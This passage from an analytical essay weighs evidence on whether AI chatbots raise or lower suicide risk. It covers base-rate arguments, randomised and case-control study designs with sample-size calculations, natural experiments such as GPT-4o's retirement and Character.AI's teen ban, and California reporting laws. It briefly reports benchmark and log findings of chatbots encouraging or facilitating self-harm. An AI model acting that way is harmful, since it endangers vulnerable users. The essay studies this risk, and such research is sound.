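The values of *a* and *b* also depend on what the user would have done otherwise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 400 of every 100,000 suicidal people die if they tell no one, 350 die if they talk to a person, and 390 die if they talk to a chatbot. Per 100,000 users, the chatbot then leads to 10 fewer deaths if they would otherwise have told no one, but 40 more if they would otherwise have talked to a person.

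| Share of users who would otherwise have talked to a person | Deaths per 100,000 without the chatbot | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 10 fewer deaths |
| 20% | 390 | No difference |
| 50% | 375 | 15 more deaths |
| 80% | 360 | 30 more deaths |

The chatbot's replies are the same in every row. What changes is whom they replace.

The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives some idea of which row is realistic, though the answers are mixed. Seventy-one percent of participants were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, and only 16% said AI was their sole source of support, which suggests that most had an alternative. But 62% had turned to AI because they didn't want to burden or worry someone, 40% because they had no one they trusted to talk to, and 21% because they feared what would happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that nobody would look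 after their husband, who has Alzheimer's, during a hospital stay.

Some people have a therapist but are unwilling to confide in them. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg had a therapist but confided in ChatGPT instead. Speaking of Suicide cites a study in which only 45% of people who died by suicide had let others know, directly or indirectly, that they were thinking of it. For many users, the right comparison may be between talking to a chatbot and telling no one, even when they have people around them.

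Still, most participants, both in care and not, agreed that AI replaced some support they would otherwise have sought. That support might have been complaining to a friend about work or calling a crisis line. The survey didn't distinguish between these, and the difference could determine whether the chatbot helped.

The comparator can also differ between the two halves of the formula. Without a chatbot, a man might have found the same information about a target through a search engine but had nobody to argue with him. In that case, the chatbot's assistance adds little to *a*, but its objections could still add a lot to *b*.

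### Published claims about the overall balance

Several writers have argued that chatbots may prevent more deaths than they cause, or that fears about them come from ignoring how many people use them. None of these writers provides the numbers missing from the estimate, but some of their arguments are stronger than others.

Speaking of Suicide counted 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbots between March 2023 and December 2025, and compared them with the 1.2 million people a week whose ChatGPT conversations show signs of suicidal planning. Freedenthal writes that we don't know how many of those people are harmed, helped or both, and she doesn't conclude that the risk is tiny. Dividing the first number by the second would be a mistake, because the 11 include only deaths that someone publicly linked to a chatbot.

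A rough estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shows how incomplete such a count could be. According to Fortune (2025), Altman reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that, if 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 may have talked to it and died anyway. The World Health Organization's figure of 720,000 deaths a year is nearer 14,000 a week. The estimate assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, and that those who died had told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts.

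Altman's number is a base rate, the number of deaths expected among that many people regardless of what ChatGPT does. It doesn't show that ChatGPT failed 1,500 people a week or that it had no effect on them. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the number by 5%, the difference would be about 75 deaths a week, or 3,900 a year. Nobody would have noticed an effect of that size, even though it would be far larger than the 11 public cases.

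Andy Masley, who describes himself as a critic of AI, uses base rates to argue that there is little to worry about. Around a billion people use chatbots each week, so many users will have poor mental health, and it will show in their conversations as it could in their use of other products. He calls the calculations very rough guesses. His argument is a good reason not to treat each alarming transcript as proof that the chatbot caused the crisis. But it doesn't show that the chatbot made no difference, just as having many sick patients doesn't show that a hospital's treatments are harmless.

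Omary and Huddleston (2026) make the most direct claim about the net effect. In *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, published by the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, they suggest that for every case of suicide or psychosis involving AI, "there may be dozens of unobserved positive outcomes". They oppose the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would require age checks for chatbots and bar minors from companion chatbots.

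That may be true, but they offer no calculation, and a positive outcome isn't necessarily a life saved. A few dozen people feeling less lonely for an evening doesn't offset a death, so the result would depend heavily on how outcomes are weighted by severity. They also write that 30 users of the companion app Replika said it had saved them from suicide, but the survey reported only that it had halted their suicidal ideation. Those users volunteered the information without being asked about suicide, though, so a direct question might have produced more such answers.

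Omary and Huddleston also point to national trends. The US suicide rate rose from about 2000, then levelled off and fell slightly after 2018, while generative AI spread. They argue that if chatbots were an important cause of suicide among the young, the rate should have risen as generative AI spread. However, ChatGPT didn't come out until late 2022, so most of the change they describe happened before it. The test is also very weak, because chatbots could cause 500 American deaths a year and raise the national total by only 1%, less than it often changes from one year to the next.

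Other changes could also hide an effect from chatbots. After the 988 crisis line launched, suicide deaths among Americans aged 15 to 34 were 11% below the forecast, and chatbots could have made that gap larger or smaller. The national figures make it unlikely that chatbots add tens of thousands of US deaths a year, but they are also poor evidence that chatbots save lives.

A different argument is that legal liability for companies could make their chatbots worse at preventing suicide. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that a California law will lead chatbots to repeat the 988 number or end the conversation at any hint of distress. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that blunt referrals can cause shame and deepen hopelessness, and that chatbots show promise as a source of support.

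A rule that makes chatbots say less could make things worse even if chatbots do net harm at present, because it removes some dissuasion along with some encouragement. It helps only if the lost encouragement would have done more harm than the lost dissuasion would have prevented. Whether it does may depend on the model. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm and discouraged it in 70% of replies, so cutting those conversations short would mostly remove dissuasion. Grok 4.20 facilitated self-harm in 7% of replies, so a rule would have more harm to prevent.

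The evidence on referrals is mixed. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, most participants whom a chatbot had referred to professional or crisis support said it should make such referrals, which doesn't fit the idea that referrals usually cause shame. But participants who more often received these referrals weren't detectably more likely to contact a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with higher odds of contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, 95% interval 1.34 to 3.49), perhaps because people with someone to call got that suggestion more often.

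Participants also ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. They ranked highest the reply that acknowledged the person and then gave crisis resources. People with no suicidal ideation in the past year clearly preferred replies that gave resources or brought in a human over replies that kept the conversation going. Those with two or more signs of serious risk had almost no preference. So the people most likely to need a handoff had the weakest preference for one, although this doesn't show that a handoff would help them less.

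## Study designs that could measure the effect on actual harm

To learn how much a reply raises or lowers someone's risk, researchers have to find out what happened to people after the conversation, and hardly any have. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to December 2025 on how generative chatbots respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Of the 29 papers included, 20 only audited the replies. The reviewers call for studies that follow users' clinical outcomes over the short and long term.

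### Assigning users to different replies

The most direct design is for a company to give different users different replies at random. Suppose it has two ways of responding to suicidal users, and its clinicians can't agree which is better. It could randomly assign each account to one of them when the user first mentions suicide, then compare how many people in each group attempt suicide or die over the next year. The company would know which reply each account received, but it would need outside records to learn what happened to the person.

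A company could also randomise the order in which users receive a new model. If it's going to replace the old model for everyone in March anyway, it could switch a random half of users in January. This would show which model is safer, but not which of the many differences between them was responsible.

Some users will leave because they dislike the new replies. They may switch to another company's chatbot, or open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did after her ban. Researchers should still count these users in their original group, because dropping them would hide the harm done by a policy that drives people away.

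No published trial of this kind appears to have counted suicide attempts or deaths. The Koko experiment came closest, but it followed people for only a few hours. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) proposes supervised experiments that would compare chatbot settings, such as levels of sycophancy or ways of ending a conversation.

### How many people a trial would need

Suicide is rare even among people who think about it, so a trial that counts deaths has to be very large. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

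$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people in the two groups who come to harm during the year. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power).

Almost 50,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023, out of a population of about 335 million. That is a rate of between 14 and 15 per 100,000. A 10% fall from a rate of 14 would bring it to 12.6, and the formula then gives 10.7 million people per group. The trial would need to detect about 150 fewer deaths among more than 21 million people.

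The table shows how much the number falls when participants are at higher risk, when researchers count attempts instead of deaths, or when the effect is larger.

| Participants and outcome | Yearly rate | People per group to detect a 10% fall | People per group to detect a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population, deaths | 0.014% | 10.7 million | 1.1 million |
| People who seriously consider suicide, deaths | 0.4% | 371,000 | 37,000 |
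| A high-risk group, attempts | 1% | 148,000 | 14,700 |
| High-risk young callers to a hotline, suicidal acts | 16.8% | 7,500 | 750 |

The 0.4% comes from the earlier figure of about one US death for every 250 adults who seriously consider suicide. The 16.8% is the rate among callers the Chinese hotline followed for a year. The 1% is a round-number assumption, and the true rate could be much higher or lower depending on whom the trial enrols.

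Detecting a 10% fall in deaths among people who seriously consider suicide would take about 742,000 participants. At least 1.35 million people show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT each week, nearly twice that number. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and may have a different risk of dying. But it suggests that the main obstacle for the largest companies is finding out who died, not finding enough participants.

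These sample sizes also apply only if everyone gets the full effect of their assigned reply. If half the participants ignore the chatbot or go elsewhere, a 10% effect shrinks to 5%, and the required sample grows from 148,000 to about 606,000. Planned attacks are much rarer than suicide attempts, so trials will probably never be able to count them.

### Paying people to stop using chatbots

Comparing two chatbot replies doesn't show whether either is better than no chatbot. To test that, researchers could randomly encourage some people to use a chatbot, or to stop, and let everyone decide for themselves. This design compares using a chatbot with whatever people would do without one. Not everyone will follow the encouragement, so researchers divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in chatbot use to estimate the effect on people who changed their use because they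 were encouraged to.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment like this with 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and detected ChatGPT messages sent from any device.

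Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.03), and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment. That group also had more in-person contact. Some participants said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. The group's emotional state and general well-being didn't change detectably.

In the 14-day group, 81% of those who finished the experiment complied fully. If everyone in the control group went back to AI after their one day, the effect on people who complied was roughly 0.12 standard deviations (0.10 divided by 0.81).

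The result is a reason to worry that chatbots replace human contact, but it doesn't show whether they raise the risk of suicide, because self-harm wasn't among the outcomes. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. All of them had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude people who rely on ChatGPT to cope at night and wouldn't give it up for that amount.

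Uneven dropout may also have biased the results. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71, which may be why 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. If the people who left the control group were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of giving up AI would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the dropouts, but that adjustment only accounts for differences they measured.

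A similar trial with suicidal people would be much harder to justify. Some of them have no other support, and taking the chatbot away from them would be the most informative but also the most dangerous. Encouraging use may be more acceptable, for example by offering a well-tested chatbot to a random half of the people on a clinic's waiting list. But such a trial would mostly measure the effect on people who are new to chatbots, and there are fewer of them every year.

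### Sudden changes to a chatbot

Companies sometimes change a chatbot for millions of people at once, which lets researchers compare outcomes before and after the change without running a trial. They also need a second group that the change didn't affect, since other events at the same time may have affected the outcomes.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o gives researchers an unusually good opportunity to measure this effect. GPT-5 replaced it in ChatGPT in August 2025, and after a backlash OpenAI restored it for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Notices cited in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) date its final retirement to early 2026. Paying users therefore lost the model, got it back and lost it again. If GPT-4o was harming or helping them, their rate of crises should have changed each time, and differently from the rate among free users, who did not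 get it back.

Researchers would have to know which model each person was talking to. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* quotes a post saying that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o might therefore have received a different model's reply when they mentioned suicide.

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied the first replacement using 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. It fitted separate trend lines to the community's mood before and after GPT-5's release. The mood was improving before the release, changed only slightly when GPT-5 came out, and then began to worsen. These results describe the community's reaction but don't show whether anyone came to harm, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had less reason to post.

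The result can also depend on the comparison group. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users who had taken up AI companions with three other groups of users. The companion users posted more often than one of these groups afterwards, but not detectably more than another. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) studied a Chinese mental health forum that introduced an AI agent, using a rival forum without one as the control. It measured how active the counsellors were, but the same approach could work for measuring crises among users.

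Character.AI created another natural experiment when it ended open-ended chats for users under 18, with a deadline of 25 November 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, who are similar in most other ways, before and after that date. Any effect would be harder to detect because the company introduced the ban gradually and, as *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes, teenagers could easily sign up with a false age.

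The ban may also have had effects of its own. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warned that children could be at risk of self-harm when they lost access. If self-harm had risen that December, the characters might have been protecting teenagers, or suddenly losing a companion might be dangerous even if having one is harmful. Researchers would need to follow the teenagers long enough to tell these explanations apart.

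We can't measure these effects with national death statistics. Suppose that 2% of Americans relied on GPT-4o for emotional support, and that losing it changed their risk of suicide by 20%. If their risk was previously average, the national total would change by only 0.4%, or about 200 deaths a year, which is too small to distinguish from normal yearly variation. A simple before-and-after comparison also couldn't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of growing chatbot use. About one in five young people now ask chatbots for mental health advice, up from one in eight a year earlier, according to RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026).

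The next opportunity comes in July 2027, when California will limit children by default to one hour in a single chat session and two hours a day, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Researchers can start collecting data now on teenagers in California and other states. If companies apply the limits nationwide, though, the other states will no longer be a useful comparison.

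### Working backwards from suicide attempts

A case-control study starts with people who have come to harm and examines what happened beforehand. Researchers could take people treated in hospital after a suicide attempt, find similar people who hadn't attempted suicide, and compare the replies both groups had received from chatbots.

Suppose a chatbot had encouraged 12 of 200 people who attempted suicide and 4 of 200 who didn't. The odds of having received encouragement would be about three times as high among those who attempted suicide (95% interval 1.0 to 9.9). This would be fairly weak evidence of a link, but the study would need only 400 people instead of hundreds of thousands.

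Choosing the comparison group is the hardest part. Its members should also have told a chatbot about a plan to kill themselves, because a comparison with ordinary chatbot users would mostly show that suicidal people talk to chatbots about suicide. Even with this group, people in a worse state may both prompt worse replies and be more likely to attempt suicide, which would make the replies look more harmful than they are.

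To reduce this problem, researchers could compare each person with themselves, checking whether a chatbot was more likely to have encouraged them in the day before an attempt than on a day of suicidal thoughts a month earlier. This accounts for differences between people that don't change, such as a long history of depression, but not for a new crisis, such as a breakup that both makes the conversation bleaker and leads to the attempt.

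Researchers running a case-control study would need chat logs, because people who have survived a suicide attempt may remember the conversation differently. To get the logs of people who died, researchers would depend on relatives, who may be more willing to share a log if they already blame the chatbot. There seems to be no published case-control study of chatbot replies and suicide attempts. Moore and colleagues collected 19 logs that resemble the cases in such a study, but they had no comparison group.

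### Linking chats to health records

Researchers could ask users for permission to link their chats to their medical records, so that the study doesn't rely on memory. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases, invite patients to donate transcripts, and ideally link the transcripts to hospital admissions, changes in medication, detentions under mental health law and self-harm.

This would be a large improvement on the Danish study, which relied on what psychiatrists happened to write down. But if clinicians report only the cases in which they suspect a chatbot, they will miss the patients whom a chatbot helped and those who never mentioned using one. Enrolling users before any harm occurs would be better. Someone who agrees in advance and later dies would still be in the study, whereas a survey would miss them.

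People who agree to let researchers read their chats and medical records will differ from those who refuse. A man who believes his neighbour is poisoning him, for example, is unlikely to agree. Users who know that someone may read their chats could also become less open about suicide. Hospital records leave out suicide attempts for which nobody sought treatment.

Linked hospital and death records would be most useful in a randomised trial, because they would show what happened to people who stopped answering questionnaires. A trial also needs much less private information than the other designs, since nobody would have to read the conversations. The company could send each participant's identity and group to an independent body, which would match participants to their records and give the researchers a table without names.

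### Asking users afterwards

The cheapest design is to ask people a few questions after an at-risk conversation. A company could contact a random sample of users that evening, the next day and two weeks later. Morrin suggests measuring how certain users are of their belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel, how strong their urge to keep chatting is, and how they slept that night. The company could add the questions that crisis lines ask about suicidal thoughts.

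Many people feel better the next day whatever a chatbot tells them, so the answers would be much more informative if the company had also randomised the chatbot's replies. The people who don't answer are a bigger problem. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users answer, and three of them (1%) report a suicide attempt. If 5% of the other 700 also attempted suicide, the true rate is 3.8%. The Sona study lost about 40% of its at-risk participants to non-response.

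### When stated intent can stand in for conduct

Researchers could detect a change in stated intent with answers from a few thousand people, but detecting a change in deaths might require millions. Whether stated intent is a good enough surrogate for deaths depends on why people's answers changed.

Stated intent predicts later suicidal thoughts and behaviour to some extent, as the early crisis-line study found. But a measure can predict harm without being a good surrogate for it. Suppose two chatbots leave their users with average intent scores of 3 and 5 out of 10. The users who scored 3 may want to die less, or they may have learned that a high answer brings more advice about helplines, in which case their risk hasn't changed.

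A change in users' answers is more likely to be real if they have no reason to hide the truth. Someone other than the chatbot should therefore ask the questions, and a high answer shouldn't end the user's conversation. Even then, some people won't be candid, and Morrin points out that the highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least. Studies should also check whether the change lasts, because many callers in the crisis-line study had suicidal thoughts again within weeks.

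Measuring only stated intent can also make a helpful conversation look like a failure. A chatbot that persuades someone to put lethal means out of reach may save their life without making them want to die any less.

To test a surrogate properly, researchers need several randomised comparisons that measure both stated intent and conduct, so they can check whether the replies that lower intent most also prevent the most attempts. The petition experiments made this kind of check for a much milder act and found that attitudes predicted signatures poorly. For suicide, the check would require a few large trials, so surrogates can't yet replace such trials.

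### Which replies researchers may compare

It would be wrong to assign anyone to a reply that the researchers believe is harmful, so trials can only compare replies that clinicians consider reasonable. Many questions about such replies are still open, including whether a chatbot should repeat a referral that a user has refused or ask about their safety instead, and whether it helps to ask what is stopping them from calling.

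One promising intervention to test is having the chatbot ask about access to lethal means. Kelly and colleagues found that no chatbot in the studies they reviewed had suggested limiting that access unprompted, so a trial could add this advice for a random half of users while the others still received the chatbot's usual responses.

Ending the conversation is a harder case. Morrin cites research in which patients did worse when therapy ended early, and compares a hard refusal to a therapist walking out. This doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal harms anyone, so clinicians can still reasonably disagree about when a chatbot should end a conversation. A trial could compare stopping with continuing, as long as an independent board can halt the trial. The board would have to monitor suicide attempts and emergency visits as well as deaths, because there may be too few deaths to give an early warning.

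Because of the restriction, trials can measure only part of the net effect. They can estimate how much a better reply lowers a person's risk, but not how much encouragement raises it. Evidence about encouragement will have to come from case-control studies, linked records and product changes, which are all more open to bias than trials.

People in the middle of a crisis can't properly weigh up a consent form, so researchers should ask for consent beforehand. If researchers learn that a participant is about to die, they have to act, whichever group that person is in. Intervening makes the two groups' outcomes more alike and the effect harder to detect, but there is no acceptable alternative.

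These rules shouldn't make it harder to run a careful trial than to make an uncontrolled change. Lee and colleagues describe how OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with little warning. OpenAI could have switched a random half of users a few weeks later than the rest. Users would have been exposed to the same two models, and comparing the groups might have shown which model was safer.

### What companies have to report

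Companies hold the chats, hospitals hold the medical records, and governments hold the death certificates, so nobody can run most of these studies alone. Morrin recommends that researchers use as little data as possible, keep names separate from transcripts, and work in secure systems with strict access controls. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised cases with researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories.

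Current law requires much less. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that run companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, starting in July 2027. They must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The office will publish this data.

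The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm. It could rise because more users are suicidal, because the chatbot has become more popular, or because the chatbot now gives a helpline number to anyone who complains about work. The law doesn't require companies to report how many people received the referrals or what they did next, and it forbids including personal information in the report. It requires companies to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, but the legal newspaper Daily Journal notes that it doesn't specify which methods are suitable.

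California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). From July 2027, companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. Companies with revenue of at least $500 million must also get an independent audit by 2029, or before release if they launch their first chatbot later, and publish a high-level summary of it.

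The law may require companies to keep some of the records that a case-control study needs. If a company notifies a parent that a child is at imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant chats for at least three years. Children whose parents received a warning but who came to no harm could serve as the comparison group. But a company may connect the child to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent, and then it doesn't seem to have to keep the chats unless it learns of serious harm.

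Researchers have no right to see any of these chats. An earlier version of the bill would have let qualified researchers read the confidential audit reports, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the version the governor signed leaves out that clause.

Other laws provide even less information. New York's law on AI companions requires companies to detect suicidal ideation and direct users to help, but not to report anything, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Mengesha and colleagues explain that under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but nobody has to publish those reports or combine them with the ones sent to national authorities. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches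 and loss of control over an AI system, so companies wouldn't have to report one user's suicide under either law.

None of these reporting duties would show how many at-risk users a company has, how its chatbot replied to a random sample of them, or how many later came to harm. A company could publish the first two now, but it would need outside records for the third.
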